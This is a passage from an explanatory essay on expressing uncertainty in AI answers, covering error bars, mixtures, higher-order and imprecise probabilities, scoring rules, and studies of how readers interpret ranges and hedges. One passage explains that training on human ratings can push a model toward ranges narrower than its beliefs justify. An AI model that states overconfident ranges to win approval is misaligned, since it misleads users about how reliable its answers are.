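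With more than two countries, a program can draw a random population for each from its distribution, repeat this thousands of times, and count how often each country is largest. Adding a third country at 47 ± 4 million lowers the first country's probability of being largest from 73% to 57%.

This calculation can change which country is given as the answer. Suppose the estimates for three countries are 50.1 ± 1, 50 ± 1 and 49 ± 10 million. FRANK would choose the country at 50.1 million, which has about a 30% chance of being the largest. The country at 49 million has about a 44% chance, because its wide error bar extends far above the other two.

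The size of the lead can also matter. In the 73% case, the answer is wrong 27% of the time, and the other country is then ahead by 3.1 million on average. A quiz contestant would lose the point however small the gap, but a company looking for the larger market would lose little by choosing one that is slightly smaller. Both could use the answer "The first country, 73%, with a lead of 3 ± 5 million".

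FRANK already has an estimate and an error bar for every country, so it has most of what it needs to calculate this probability.

### A number that may answer the wrong question

A user asks for the population of a city. The system is 80% sure that "the city" means the municipality, with 2.1 ± 0.1 million people, and 20% sure that it means the metropolitan area, with 7.3 ± 0.3 million. The overall mean is 0.8 × 2.1 + 0.2 × 7.3, or 3.14 million. If reading k has probability w<sub>k</sub>, mean μ<sub>k</sub> and standard deviation σ<sub>k</sub>, the overall variance is

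σ² = Σ w<sub>k</sub>σ<sub>k</sub>² + Σ w<sub>k</sub>(μ<sub>k</sub> − μ)² = 0.026 + 4.326 = 4.35.

A single error bar would therefore be 3.1 ± 2.1 million. The arithmetic is correct, but 3.1 million is far from the estimate under either reading. A reader who assumed a Gaussian would assign a 56% probability to a population between 2.5 and 6.3 million, while the system assigns that range only about 0.01%.

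Stating a level doesn't solve the problem. The equal-tailed 95% interval runs from 1.9 to 7.6 million, but most of that range has little or no probability. Two separate ranges, 1.9 to 2.3 million and 6.7 to 7.9 million, also contain 95% of the probability, with a combined width of 1.6 million instead of 5.7 million.

The better report is "2.1 ± 0.1 million in the municipality (80%), or 7.3 ± 0.3 million in the metropolitan area (20%)". The choice between readings is discrete, so it gets a probability, and the population under each reading is a number, so it gets an error bar. A user who knows which area they meant can ignore the percentages and use the figure for that area. The percentages matter more when another program has to use the answer and can't ask which area was meant. If the system can ask the user, it should, because the difference between the readings accounts for more than 99%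 of the variance.

The same form suits a figure that may be invented or copied from a bad source. Suppose a language model gives a country's population as 63 million, with a 95% probability that the figure comes from a real census. The error bar is 0.3 million if it does and 20 million if it doesn't, because the model then has only a rough estimate of the population. Combining the two cases gives a standard deviation of 4.5 million, which is 15 times too wide if the figure is genuine and less than a quarter of the proper width if it isn't.

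The width of the range here depends heavily on the confidence level. The 90% range extends about 0.6 million either way and the 99% range about 26 million, which is 44 times as wide. For a Gaussian, the 99% range is only 1.6 times as wide as the 90% range. A user who saw only the 90% range would not know about the 5% chance that the figure is worthless. If the answer were "63 ± 0.3 million, 95% likely to be a real census figure", they would know to check whether the figure came from a census.

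Developers could get such reports from repeated sampling. If 16 of 20 replies are close to 2.1 million and four are close to 7.3 million, a program can report two groups, with shares of 80% and 20%, instead of averaging them. Developers would still have to check whether the shares are calibrated and, separately, how often the error bars for the correct reading contain the true value.

### Dates, small counts and grades

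Some answers have only a few plausible values, so each value can have its own probability, but a wrong answer close to the true value is better than one far from it.

Suppose a system believes that a historical figure had three children (60%), four (30%) or five (10%). The mean and standard deviation are 3.5 ± 0.7 children. The list of probabilities is hardly longer, uses only whole numbers of children, and shows that three is the most likely. It also avoids the need for a range that contains exactly 68% of the probability. No range of whole numbers does so here, since "three" contains 60% and "three or four" contains 90%. A tester who checks the coverage of a range should compare it with the probability the range actually contains, not the level requested.

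Listing each possible value of a count with its probability works well when only a few values are likely. If the count has a standard deviation of 1, five values usually hold nearly all the probability. If the standard deviation is 10, covering 95% of the probability takes about 40 values, and an error bar is easier to read.

When the answer is a date, different users may need different parts of the same list of probabilities. Suppose a parcel will arrive on Tuesday (50%), Wednesday (30%), Thursday (15%) or Friday (5%). Someone who can stay at home for only one day should choose Tuesday, and needs only "Tuesday, 50%". Someone who needs the parcel by Wednesday evening also needs the Wednesday figure, because the chance that it arrives in time is 50% + 30% = 80%.

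An error bar can also misrepresent a date that has only a few possible values. Suppose the year on a worn gravestone reads 18?4, and the missing digit is equally likely to be a 3 or an 8. The mean and standard deviation give 1859 ± 25, which is centred on an impossible year, since the year must end in 4. "1834 or 1884, 50% each" is more accurate.

Grades have an order but not always equal steps. Hurricanes are graded from category 1 to category 5, and the increase in damage from 1 to 2 differs from the increase from 4 to 5. A forecast of "category 3.2 ± 0.6" treats those steps as equal, while a list of probabilities for each category doesn't need that assumption.

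A stated confidence in the most likely category doesn't show how far off the forecast might be. Suppose two systems both forecast "category 3, 60%" for a storm. System A gives 20% each to categories 2 and 4, while System B gives 20% each to categories 1 and 5. If the storm is a category 3, a Brier score summed over the five categories is 0.24 for both. To reward forecasts for being close to the right category, a tester can use a version of the continuous ranked probability score, which sums the squared errors on yes-or-no questions such as "Is it category 2 or below?" System A then scores 0.08 and System B 0.16. Lower is better, so A does better because it put its remaining probability closer to category 3.

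### Does "10%" need an error bar?

A doctor may ask a system how likely a patient is to have stomach cancer. If the system answers "10%", should it add "give or take 3 points"?

A percentage should have an error bar if it is the share of a clinic's patients who have cancer, because a share is an estimated quantity. If 10 of 100 past patients had cancer, the estimate is 10% with a standard error of 3 points. The dispute is about the percentage for a single patient, who either has cancer or doesn't.

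In the forum thread *Error margins*, one contributor argues that putting an error bar on such a probability is a mistake, because there is no "real probability" for it to contain. Another shows that someone who thinks an event's probability is equally likely to be 80% or 60% should say 70%, since 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Henry Kyburg argues more generally in *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013) that a joint distribution can always replace probabilities of probabilities.

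Putting an error bar on a probability also leads to a regress. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) asks why someone uncertain about a probability should be certain about the measure of that uncertainty. If the 10% needs an error bar of 3 points, the 3 seems to need one too. But the same is true of an error bar on a population estimate, and people sensibly stop adding layers when another wouldn't change what they do.

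The stronger argument for a single number is that it is enough to decide a single bet. Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, which dates from the 1980s, accepts this but describes a case where the number leaves something out. A faulty machine makes coins, of which 49% have two heads, 49% have two tails and 2% are fair. A coin picked at random from this machine has a 50% chance of landing heads, the same as an ordinary coin, so anyone betting on one toss should treat the two coins alike.

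If a test toss of the machine's coin lands heads, the chance of heads on the next toss rises from 50% to 99%, while a test toss of the ordinary coin leaves it at 50%. Someone who wins £1 for a correct guess should therefore pay up to 49 pence to see a test toss of the machine's coin, and nothing to see one of the ordinary coin. A report of "50%" alone doesn't show whether more evidence is worth buying.

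Whether a bet is repeated also matters. *Error margins* compares a fair coin with a roughly carved disk, painted red on one side and blue on the other. In 100 tosses, the coin has about a 0.0016% chance of landing heads more than 70 times. If every bias of the disk is equally likely, the disk has about a 30% chance of landing red that often. A gambler who bets on red 100 times therefore takes a much bigger risk than one who bets on heads 100 times, even though a single bet on either has a 50% chance of winning.

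### What the range refers to

Pearl uses a football match to explain how a probability can have a spread. The team's star player may be suspended (60%), the field may be dry (70%), and the players may be promised a bonus (20%). Depending on how these turn out, the team's chance of winning is between 40% and 70%. The average over all eight combinations is 53%, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points. If a bettor learns that the star will play and that the forecast favours rain, the average rises to about 56% and the standard deviation falls to 6.3 points. The same model gives both the probability and its spread, so Pearl sees no need for a separate theory of probabilities about probabilities.

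The spread depends on which unknowns the model includes. If Pearl counted the final score among them, the chance of winning would become either 0 or 100%, with a standard deviation of 50 points. Pearl excludes consequences of the event for this reason. A bell that rings only if a coin lands heads would reveal the result, but its existence shouldn't make anyone less confident that the chance of heads is 50%. A range on a probability is therefore incomplete without a list of the unknowns it covers, as in "53%, and between 40% and 70% once we know the team, the weather and the bonus".

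The forum post *Ranges of Probabilities* interprets the range as a forecast of one's own later opinion. One forecaster gives a candidate a 36.5% chance of winning an election and another gives 30% to 43%. Both would bet at the same odds, but the second also reports how far new evidence might move the estimate. The post compares someone who has seen 6 red balls in 10 draws from an urn with someone who has seen 60 in 100. It puts the probability of red on the next draw at 60% for both, although the uniform starting belief it describes implies 58.3% and 59.8%. One more red ball raises the 58.3% by 3.2 points and the 59.8% by 0.4.

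Pearl's discussion of the cancer patient challenges this interpretation. Before the doctor asks any questions, the 10% may reflect only how common the disease is at the clinic. After a full interview it may still be 10%, but based on much more evidence. If the patient refuses to answer anything, the doctor's opinion won't change, yet the doctor knows no more than before. Pearl concludes that confidence depends on the unknowns themselves, not on whether anyone will resolve them. That better describes how much the doctor knows, but a forecast of how much the opinion will change is more useful for deciding whether to wait before ordering an invasive test, because waiting doesn't help if the patient will never answer.

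### Ranges instead of single probabilities

Some philosophers argue that the evidence may not support any single probability. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, illustrates this view before rejecting it. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste from a bag. The probability that the next object will be toothpaste is hard to pin down, and 54% is hard to defend over 18% or 91%, so giving a range such as 10% to 80% seems more honest. The range doesn't assign weights to the values within it, so nobody can average them into one number.

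The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) supports giving a probability as a range with a well-known experiment. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, which implies they think red is likelier. They also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to one on "red or yellow", which implies they think blue is likelier. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, but a range can, because red has a probability of exactly 1/3 while blue could be anywhere from zero to 2/3. However, people may just suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the unknown mixture, and some experiments have found the pattern less common than one would expect from its fame.

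Ranges also arise when a system knows the parts of a calculation but not how they are related. Suppose an answer needs two facts, and each has an 80% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, both facts are right 64% of the time. If the system doesn't know how the errors are related, the probability could be anywhere from 60% (the errors never coincide) to 80% (they always do). Reporting this range shows that the probability depends on how the errors are related, which reporting only 64% would hide.

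Elga objects that giving a range for a probability can lead to bad decisions. Suppose someone puts the probability of rain between 10% and 80% and is offered two bets, one straight after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Bet A is attractive when the probability of rain is below 60%, and Bet B when it is above 40%, so anyone with a single probability will want at least one of them. Someone with the range can't tell whether either bet is good, so it seems reasonable for them to refuse each one, and they may turn down a certain $5.

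They could avoid this by betting as if the probability were the midpoint, 45%. Elga replies that if the evidence is too vague to justify a probability of exactly 45%, it is also too vague to justify paying exactly $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains.

Several defenders of ranges, including Chandler in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, have answered with decision rules that forbid refusing both bets, and Elga has since accepted that such rules exist. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue instead that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that difficulty in choosing bets wouldn't prove that the range misdescribes the belief. That is a fair defence of ranges as a description of belief, but a user who has to act on an answer still needs a rule for turning the range into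 a choice.

Very wide ranges can also be hard to narrow. Evidence that falls short of proof never narrows a starting range of 0 to 100%, because the range includes values so close to 0 or 100% that the evidence barely moves them. With a starting range of 5% to 95%, evidence that is nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false narrows the range to between 32% and 99.4%.

### Whether anyone can check the range

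Testers can't measure coverage for a range on the probability of a single event, because the event either happens or doesn't. The range "10% to 20%" contains neither 0% nor 100%, so the outcome can't show whether the range was right.

A range of probabilities is also harder to score than a single probability. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) uses a theorem by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane that such imprecise probabilities have no strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only an honest report gets the best expected score). Developers can use the Brier score to train a model to state a single probability honestly, but they have no equivalent for a range of probabilities.

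*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents the confidence a language model expresses in a sentence such as "It's probably Canberra" as a beta distribution over the probabilities that different readers might take from it. The distribution's mean is the typical interpretation, and its concentration measures how closely readers agree. The method adjusts the mean using records of which answers were right, but leaves the concentration unchanged because there is no natural target to adjust it toward.

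A range around a probability can be tested if it predicts what the model's probability will be after it sees specified evidence. For example, a model could report "60% now, and a 90% chance of ending up between 35% and 85% after a web search". The developer can observe the later probability by running the search. Over many questions, about 90% of such ranges should contain the later probability, and the later probabilities should have the same average as the earlier ones. If the later ones are consistently lower, the model was overconfident before it searched, or the search is making it too cautious.

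## How people read probabilities and error bars

A system can report a perfectly calibrated 90% range and still mislead a reader who takes it for a guarantee or doesn't notice it. Psychologists have tested how people read reports of uncertainty, mostly using graphs and news articles and less often AI answers.

### Error bars that researchers misread

Even people who publish error bars misunderstand them. *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005) describes a test of 473 researchers who had published in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medical journals. Each adjusted an online figure showing two averages with error bars until the difference between the averages looked just statistically significant. By the usual standard, a difference is significant if one at least that large would arise less than 5% of the time when the true averages are equal.

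Whether two error bars can overlap when the difference between the averages is significant depends on what the bars show. Suppose the average weights of two separate flocks of rams each have a standard error of 1 kg. The difference then has a standard error of √2, or about 1.4 kg, and becomes significant at the 5% level at about 2.8 kg. With a difference of that size, bars of one standard error have a gap of 0.8 kg between them, while bars showing 95% confidence intervals overlap by about 1.1 kg. If the averages come from one flock before and after a change of feed, the bars alone can't show whether the difference is significant, because comparing each animal with itself removes the differences between animals.

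Many of the researchers had "severe misconceptions" about error bars. They didn't adequately distinguish standard errors from confidence intervals, or recognize that it matters whether the two averages being compared are independent.

Readers can easily confuse standard errors with standard deviations because journals use error bars for both, sometimes without saying which. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) cites a review of the error bars that *Nature Methods* printed in 2012. The review found that 49% showed a standard error, 42% showed a standard deviation, and 5% came with no explanation. With 1,000 measurements, the standard deviation is more than 30 times the standard error of the mean, so a reader who mistakes one for the other will be badly misled.

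### A bar for the average or for a single case

A clearly labelled error bar can also mislead if it shows something other than what the reader wants to know. Hofman and colleagues asked people to imagine sliding a boulder across ice against an equally skilled opponent, for a prize of 250 "Ice Dollars". They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 metres for the standard one. The distance of a single slide had a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so the special boulder would win only 57% of the time.

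Some participants saw 95% confidence intervals for the two averages. These extended about 1 metre either way because each average came from 1,000 slides. Others saw intervals that contain 95% of individual slides, which extended 30 metres either way. The table shows the average answers when the caption described only the interval in the graph.

| | Shown intervals for the averages | Shown intervals for single slides | Correct value |
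|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of winning | 86% | 67% | 57% |
| Price they would pay for the special boulder | 80 | 50 | 17.5 |

The correct price assumes a buyer who is indifferent to risk, and both groups would have paid far too much. Cohen's *d*, a common measure of the gap between two groups, is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Hofman and colleagues found a *d* of 1.29 for the estimated chance of winning. Captions that described both kinds of interval reduced it to 0.40. In all, they analysed answers from 1,743 people who had passed an attention check.

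In a second experiment, with 1,830 people, some saw a special boulder that slid 116 metres on average and had a 76% chance of winning, 19 points higher than the weaker boulder's. Estimates of the chance of winning were only 3 points higher than for the weaker boulder among people who saw intervals for the averages, and 10 points higher among those who saw intervals for single slides.

The same mistake is easy to make in an AI answer. A user who asks how long the drive to the airport takes probably wants to know about one drive. An answer of "40 minutes, give or take 1" could be correct for the average of a thousand drives, but a user who relied on it for a single drive could miss a flight.

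### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

The largest set of experiments on whether reporting uncertainty reduces trust suggests that a numeric range reduces it very little and a vague warning reduces it more. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total.

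In one experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global temperature. For unemployment, some saw only the estimate of 1,484,000 people. Others also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows Cohen's *d* for each kind of report compared with the estimate alone, pooled over the four experiments.

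| | Numeric range | Statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The two reports gave different information. The range limits the error to about 5%, but a reader told only "somewhat higher or lower" could reasonably imagine a much larger error. A small loss of trust can also be justified. As van der Bles and colleagues point out, someone who had never thought of an unemployment figure as uncertain has good reason to trust it a little less after learning that it is.

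When the researchers halved or doubled the range, readers didn't find the number significantly more or less certain. The researchers suggest that readers had no context for judging whether the range was wide. Few people know whether 71,000 is a lot of unemployed people, but most could understand "within 5%".

In an experiment with eight versions of a news article, trust in the number fell when it was written as "116,000 (±99,000)" (a *d* of about 0.35), but not detectably when it was written as "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)". In a later experiment on migration, neither format significantly reduced trust, so it is uncertain whether printing both ends of a range is better.

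The researchers also tested a live BBC News article with 1,531 readers. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly less certain (*d* = 0.19) and had no significant effect on trust in it or in the statisticians.

Other studies were less reassuring. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites one in which people shown a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less general trust in scientists than people shown a single number. A small average effect can also hide opposite reactions. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, in several studies of health risks 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as the opposite.

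### Why people like narrow ranges

Even users who trust answers with ranges may prefer a narrow range that misses the true value to a wide one that contains it. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) describe an earlier experiment of theirs. Participants saw two estimates of the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and learned that the true number was 159. Although only the wide range contains 159, 90% of participants preferred the narrow one.

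That preference is defensible. The narrow range is useful and nearly right, and its midpoint is 14 countries off, compared with 16 for the wide range. The Winkler score adds a penalty for misses to the width of the range, so lower is better. At the 90% level, the narrow range scores 190 and the wide range 250. At the 95% level, the penalty for a miss doubles, so the narrow range scores 370 while the wide range stays at 250.

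The preference for narrow ranges becomes a problem if developers train a model on it. Many chat models learn partly from human ratings. People compare two replies, and training makes the kind they prefer more common. A rater who doesn't know the true number can see that a range is wide but can't see that a narrow range misses the number. Yaniv and Foster describe the same imbalance in conversation, where a listener rewards an informative estimate immediately but can reward an accurate one only after learning the truth.

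A model trained this way would learn to give ranges narrower than its beliefs justify. This could partly explain why models' 90% ranges contain the true value less than 90% of the time, but the text models learn from is also full of narrow ranges. Comparing a model's ranges before and after training on ratings would help separate the two causes. Developers can avoid the problem by scoring ranges against known answers with a proper scoring rule and having human raters judge only the wording.

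People may also read a range differently from how a statistician means it. In one of Yaniv and Foster's 1997 studies, 44 students answered 42 questions, choosing how precise to be as if a friend had asked. Their ranges contained the truth only 55% of the time, but the truth lay within one and a half widths of the midpoint 80% of the time. Someone who hears "1920 to 1930" from such a speaker would need to widen it to 1910 to 1940 to reach that 80%. Yaniv and Foster argue that people in conversation give a range to show roughly how large an error to expect, without promising that it contains the truth. A user who reads a well-calibrated 90% range this way will be more cautious than necessary.

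### What readers take from "likely" and "about"

Words such as "likely" avoid the false precision of "63%", but different readers take them to mean different probabilities. Formal scales also differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has defined "very likely" as a probability between 90% and 99%. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale informed by research on how people understand such phrases, with "very likely" between 80% and 90% and "likely" between 55% and 70%. A reader who has the climate panel's scale in mind will therefore underestimate the risk of error in an answer described as "very likely" on the other scale.

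*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much ordinary readers vary. Five people rated the confidence of each of 10,000 hedged sentences from 0 to 100. The researchers calculated an average rating for each of five levels of confidence, using only raters who had followed the instructions carefully. They then kept only the ratings within one standard deviation of the average for their level. About a quarter of the 50,000 ratings remained. If all the raters had been like the careful ones and their ratings had followed a Gaussian curve, about two thirds would have remained. Carelessness explains some of the difference, since some people gave 100 to refusals to answer.

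Hedge words for numbers are just as imprecise. Ferson, O'Rawe and colleagues (2015), in *Natural language of uncertainty*, asked online workers for the smallest and largest values that phrases such as "about 2300" could mean, and analysed 6,038 of the resulting ranges.

| Wording before the number | Gave a single exact value | Gave a range narrower than rounding implies |
|---|---|---|
| "exactly" | 97% | 99% |
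| no hedge word | 94% | 98% |
| "about" | 0% | 48% |
| "around" | 0% | 42% |
| "roughly" | under 1% | 40% |

In the second row, nearly everyone took a number without a hedge word to mean exactly that number, which suggests that rounding a number isn't enough to tell readers it is approximate. Adding "about" widened the ranges, but nearly half were still narrower than ordinary rounding would imply. For "about 60 million", rounding to the nearest ten million implies 55 to 65 million. If readers treat it as they treated the phrases in this test, about half will picture a narrower range and the rest one at least as wide. "About", "around", "approximately" and "roughly" had similar effects, so a system can't signal different amounts of doubt by switching between them.

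People reading in passing may not notice words like "estimated" and "around". Van der Bles and colleagues found that news readers saw "an estimated 116,000" and "around 101,000" as no more uncertain than the bare figures. This is compatible with the result from Ferson and colleagues, who showed people pairs of sentences that differed only in the hedge and asked directly for the limits, whereas the news readers had no reason to dwell on one word.

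People who hear that a project will take "1 year" expect a wider range of completion times than people who hear the same period in smaller units. Similarly, unnecessary digits probably make an estimate seem more reliable than it is.

### Training models to choose the right hedge

Language models often sound certain even when their answers vary across repeated samples. Eikema and colleagues trained three small open models to hedge in words that match how consistently they answer. For each training question, they sampled ten answers from the model and measured how often the other answers agreed with each one. If the agreement was 60%, they chose "likely" from their scale, had another model add the word to the answer, and trained the original model on the result.

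They scored the match between wording and consistency on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 means the two are unrelated. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), started at 0.52. Asking it to express uncertainty raised the score to 0.58, and the training raised it to 0.78. The gains carried over to two other sets of questions, and the share of correct answers fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

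A model trained this way can still be badly calibrated, because a consistent answer may be wrong. Its wording can also confuse readers. When asked who directed a film, one trained model replied that it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley had. This sounds like a denial, but Elsley was the model's answer. "My best guess is Bryan Elsley, but I'm probably wrong" would be clearer.

Yeh and colleagues (2026) adjust a model's confidence based on its record of right and wrong answers before choosing words to express it. Their program looks up hedges that are usually interpreted as close to the adjusted confidence, and another model rewrites the answer to include them. In the best case, this reduced calibration error by 58% on questions like those used for the adjustment. But language models, not people, rated the hedges in the program's list. When Tao and colleagues asked GPT-5 to rate hedged sentences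 directly, its ratings typically differed from the human average by about 14 points. A small model trained on human ratings was off by about 7 points, on a test limited to sentences that several people had rated similarly.

Tao and colleagues also found that, on one set of factual questions, GPT-5-mini was better calibrated when they asked it to hedge in words than when they asked for a percentage. Its expected calibration error was 21 points with words and 32 points with percentages. The percentages were better at separating right answers from wrong ones, though, with an AUROC of 0.74 compared with 0.60.

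All three methods express uncertainty about a whole statement, which suits discrete answers. For an estimated quantity, both "likely" and a percentage need a stated tolerance for how close the estimate must be to count as correct.

### What users think an AI system knows

People can barely tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones when the answers don't express uncertainty. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read answers and explanations from three models and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Each person judged 40 answers to either multiple-choice or trivia questions.

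With the models' ordinary explanations, people's ratings had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. The models' own token probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same questions, so the explanations didn't convey information the models had about which answers were doubtful. People were also clearly overconfident in the models on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may have exaggerated this, because the researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, and the models got only 50% to 55% of them right.

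In a follow-up, the researchers had the models open with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanation. People's confidence in the answers rose with the confidence of the wording, as it should. Longer explanations also made people more confident but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, so a model that explains every answer at length gains more trust than its accuracy justifies.

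Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's token probability. In this subset, people were better calibrated and better at spotting wrong answers, but their own choices on the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most lacked the specialist knowledge to find a better answer, so knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help them choose one.

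Users who can check an answer may treat a confidence report simply as a signal to check it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), some participants used highlighted doubtful words as an "attention guide" to what to verify. Others complained that they couldn't tell how the system had arrived at its certainty, or that its certainty didn't match the quality of the answers. Some trusted the AI without checking.

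The models in Steyvers and colleagues' study are old, and every answer in it was discrete. Trials that show users a numeric range around an AI system's own estimate are hard to find, though two studies come close. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) had people choose between an AI's prediction of a house price and their own, but the intervals it tested applied to the AI's explanations, not its price predictions. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) gave people one of five randomly chosen levels of advice from a language model on each of two estimation questions, and compared their estimates before and after. Repeating that study with a narrow range added to the advice for some participants and a wide range for others would show whether people give less weight to an uncertain estimate. For now, the best evidence is about official statistics, and users may interpret a chatbot's range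 differently from one published by a statistics office.

### What developers ask of their models

Some developers publish guidance on how their models should express confidence. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to be calibrated and open about how confident it is, a general requirement that doesn't single out numbers. OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, suggested phrases such as "I think" for a best guess that could well be wrong. It also ranked outcomes from best to worst, starting with a confident right answer and ending with a confident wrong one. OpenAI has since revised the document several times, so its current wording may differ.

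When a model estimates a quantity, it should give a range and state the range's confidence level. A ranking of right and wrong answers is little help for such estimates.

### Two answers, rewritten

The table applies these findings to the car that won't start and the UK's population in 2011, using the same beliefs as before.

| Question | Written badly | Written well |
|---|---|---|
| Which part has failed? | "It's likely the battery. Batteries lose capacity as they age, and cold weather slows the reactions that produce current, which is why so many cars fail to start in winter." | "Probably the battery (60%), or else the starter motor (38%). These figures come from past repairs of cars with the same symptoms. Test the battery before you replace it." |
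| How many people lived in the UK in 2011? | "Around 63,018,442, although the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower." | "63 million. There is a 90% chance that the true figure was between 62.5 and 63.5 million, which would put my answer within 1% of it." |

The revised answer about the car uses percentages instead of "likely" because readers and published scales differ on what such words mean. It drops the general remarks about batteries because longer explanations made people more confident without making them better judges. It gives the source of its figures because users complained that they couldn't tell where a system's certainty came from. It also suggests a test so that the owner can act on the doubt, which the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study had no way to do.

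The population answer gives a range instead of "somewhat higher or lower" because a vague warning reduced trust more than a numeric range did. It drops "around" because news readers didn't notice the word, and it drops the extra digits because a more precise number seems more certain. It includes the confidence level because even researchers confuse one kind of error bar with another. It adds "within 1%" because readers hardly responded to the width of a range when they had no context for it. Raters might well prefer "62.9 to 63.1 million", as most people preferred the narrow estimate of UN membership, but by the system's own estimate that range has only a 25% chance of containing the true figure.
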